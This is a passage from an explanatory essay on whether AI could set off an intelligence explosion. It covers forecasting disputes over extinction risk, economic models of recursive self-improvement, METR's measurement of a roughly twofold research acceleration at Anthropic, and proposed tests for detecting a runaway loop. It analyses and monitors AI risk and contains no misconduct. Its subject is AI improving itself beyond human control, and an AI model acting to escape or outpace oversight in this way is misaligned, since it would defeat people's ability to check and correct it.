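Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible" and that are compatible with "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks which range they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. Nielsen had made a similar point about people who dismiss the Singularity, and Alexander had made one about anyone who has to act.

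Hickman also values seeing how a forecast changes over time. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% by February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. During the same weeks, newspapers and magazines published confident articles on both sides. The example shows how useful numbers can be when news keeps arriving and the answer comes within months. It is less informative about forecasts for 2100, since the worried forecasters and the sceptics in the institute's study expected the news up to 2030 to barely narrow their disagreement.

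In another example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The other gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. Hickman says the difference in how far they would move shows where the two disagree.

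The sceptic's numbers are incoherent, however. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the present risk, ten times the one in a million the sceptic claims. Hickman calls the sceptic's change tenfold, which would have been coherent, but it is a thousandfold. Her slip helps her argument, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would make it more serious.

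None of this fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification, because an unavoidable judgment can still be a poor reason for forbidding something. They think people who want restrictions have the burden of proof, and that opponents needn't prove the risk is low. Facts about forecasting can't establish or refute this political principle. Someone who thinks governments should also protect people from uncertain dangers will assign the burden differently. One reader of their essay pointed out that if the estimates are as unreliable as they say, they also need to explain their confidence that restrictions would increase the risk.

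To choose a policy, a government would need one estimate of the risk with the policy and another without it. A single probability isn't enough, even if it is accurate. Suppose a large asteroid is on course for the Earth and everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it. The probability of a disaster is then close to zero, but canceling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. The surveys mostly ask for the chance of a catastrophe without specifying what governments and companies do to prevent one, so two people can give 2% and 20% because they expect different laws.

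## Measuring the mechanism before the event

Besides asking researchers whether they think an explosion would follow human-level machines, people can measure how strongly AI already speeds up its own improvement. Good's loop can run away only if each improvement in AI leads to a proportionally larger one, and that depends on quantities people can estimate today. A claim that the loop is already strong enough, or will be once AI does half of all AI research, could turn out to be wrong long before any singularity.

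### How one improvement leads to the next

In their economic model of the loop, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate three links:

1. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable. The model rates algorithms by how little computing power they need to reach a given level of ability. (The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026.)
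2. More capable systems add to the research effort, which also includes human researchers and computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. This link allows for the possibility that each discovery makes the next one harder.

The strength of a link is roughly the percentage gain at its end for each 1% gain at its start, and the strength of the loop is the product of all three. Suppose researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient, and their laboratory adds no staff or chips:

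| Strength of the loop | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 12% | 14.4% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6% | 3.6% |

With a strength of 1.2, the gains grow each round, while with 0.6 they shrink and total only about 25%. A strength above 1 corresponds to a positive e in the hyperbolic equation. Real progress doesn't come in rounds, and in the continuous version of the model, progress under a weak loop slows but never stops.

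### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Much of the argument concerns the third link. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research productivity was falling in almost every area they studied. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

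Falling research productivity isn't enough to break the loop, though people often cite it against an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is slightly more than four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had designed their own successors, and research effort had risen in proportion to density, the loop would have had a strength of about five. For the American economy as a whole, by contrast, the figures of Bloom and his co-authors imply only about a third of a doubling in productivity for each doubling of research effort.

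Estimates of the return for AI software fall both above and below 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of exactly 1. But the estimates they collect of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a modern system. If research effort still triples, the return could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

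In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He doubts the claim because new ideas are hard to find, chips have physical limits, and one step that can't go faster will hold up all the others. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement, for instance in the ratings of chess programs.

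The last argument depends on the scale used to measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, also rises by a steady number of points (about 4.5) each time computing power doubles. But if every point increases research effort by the same percentage, those increases compound. Cunningham and colleagues point out that changing the scale doesn't change the strength of the loop, so a straight line on a chart of test scores can't show that an explosion is impossible. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because changing the scale doesn't remove a step that holds up research.

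### A rough estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, if the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. They assume that AI hardly helped researchers at the start of that period, and they use a claim from an Anthropic survey that it later made staff four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which puts the loop's strength at a little under 0.6.

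The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. It also measures how much faster people work, and research needs computing power too. However, an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the loop already exceeds. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, it is about 42%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

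In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of only 0.1 to 0.2 if he means the same quantity. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain required far more computing power and money than the one before, and that progress had not accelerated. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he might be the next to do so, and that everyone needs better data.

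### A twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which amounts to a sustained doubling of the pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September it still did not consider the threshold met. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's estimate at the time was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This was a weak negative result, because that estimate doesn't exclude a doubling.

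METR, which also supported the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On November 5 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the measured speedup on Anthropic's version of the index at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

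If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just short of Anthropic's threshold, but the uncertainty is much larger than the shortfall. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A few days before the report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

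The evidence has serious gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. It also reports that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

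It is also hard to separate AI's contribution from other changes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an earlier acceleration at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several things changed within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

Even a genuine doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose that growing staff and growing computing power would by themselves improve AI at a rate p. A loop of strength s adds s·p, then s²·p, and so on, so for any s below 1 the total is

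p + s·p + s²·p + … = p/(1 − s).

With s = 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it would slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips. If AI contributed little to progress before October 2025, and the new pace has settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a strength s of about 0.2 to 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of a little under 0.6 implies slightly more than twice the old pace, which is close to what METR found. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 implies at most 1.25 times the old pace. METR's result therefore suggests that he underestimated the loop's strength, but it is consistent with his view that the strength is below 1.

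A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a twofold acceleration. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to see whether the pace keeps rising when staff and computing power grow no faster than before, which takes more than one year of data from one company.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

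The company produced these figures from its own records, including internal messages, and outsiders can't easily reproduce them. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true effect could be larger. Tracking the pace of progress as the share rises will provide more useful evidence. If AI comes to lead 80% of the work and progress is no faster, that will count heavily against an explosion.

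METR tried a more direct test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones. Such an agent could produce a real acceleration that soon stops. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. If that stage then needs a tenth as much computing power, the total falls to 55% of the original. Even if that stage needed none, training would still use half the original amount.

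### Results named before they arrived

The table gives the results that would matter most for each measure, and whether anyone named one beforehand:

| Measure | Would raise confidence in an explosion | Would lower it | Did anyone name a result in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per index point | Well above 15% | Well below 15%, even as AI does more of the work | Cunningham and colleagues named 15%, without a date |
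| Pace of progress at Anthropic | It keeps rising without faster growth in staff or chips | It settles or falls back | Anthropic named a doubling, as a trigger for its safety rules |
| Share of research that AI leads | Progress speeds up as the share rises | The share rises but progress doesn't speed up | Apparently not |
| AI agents in the speedrun | Gains keep coming as spending rises | Gains soon level off | Apparently not |

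The clearest forecast came from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It defined "effective compute" as the extra computing power a company would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration uses a different measure and doesn't settle that question, but both groups might well give higher probabilities now.

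Some people have already had to revise their views. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario put a twofold speed-up several months later than it arrived. By Bayes' theorem, METR's report should change Greenblatt's mind more than that of someone who had expected a doubling. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the *AI 2027* forecasters also revised their dates after METR's report came out.

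In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. To make this view easier to test, he lists what to track and makes predictions about data that Anthropic had just released. Repeated breakthroughs by large groups of agents on problems that smaller groups couldn't solve would count against his view.

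### Before and after full automation

Suppose careful measurements in 2027 put the loop's strength at 0.5. It could still exceed 1 once machines do all the research, because until then human work limits how much better AI can speed research up. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can never become more than ten times as fast, however good the machines are. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If machines took over that last tenth, the limit would disappear, and progress could jump without any sign of it in earlier measurements.

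Cunningham and colleagues' model supports the same point in terms of spending. They show that, if laboratories spend efficiently, a more capable AI adds to research effort in proportion to its share of the research budget. On the estimates they cite, a gain of one index point is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. It would therefore increase total research effort by 15% only if running AI researchers took up between about half and all of the budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the present share. It is probably low but rising fast, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a similar figure, the share of research spending that goes to capital.

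Full automation might not be enough either. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments still took half the budget after machines had replaced every researcher, the loop would only just reach 1 on the most favourable of those estimates and would fall well short on the least favourable. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

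Laboratories could settle part of this before they automate everything. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI replacing people to cut the cost. If ten times as much AI labour produced hardly any more progress without extra computing power, an explosion driven by software alone would look much less likely. If it produced several times as much progress, the shortage of chips would be a much weaker reason to doubt such an explosion.
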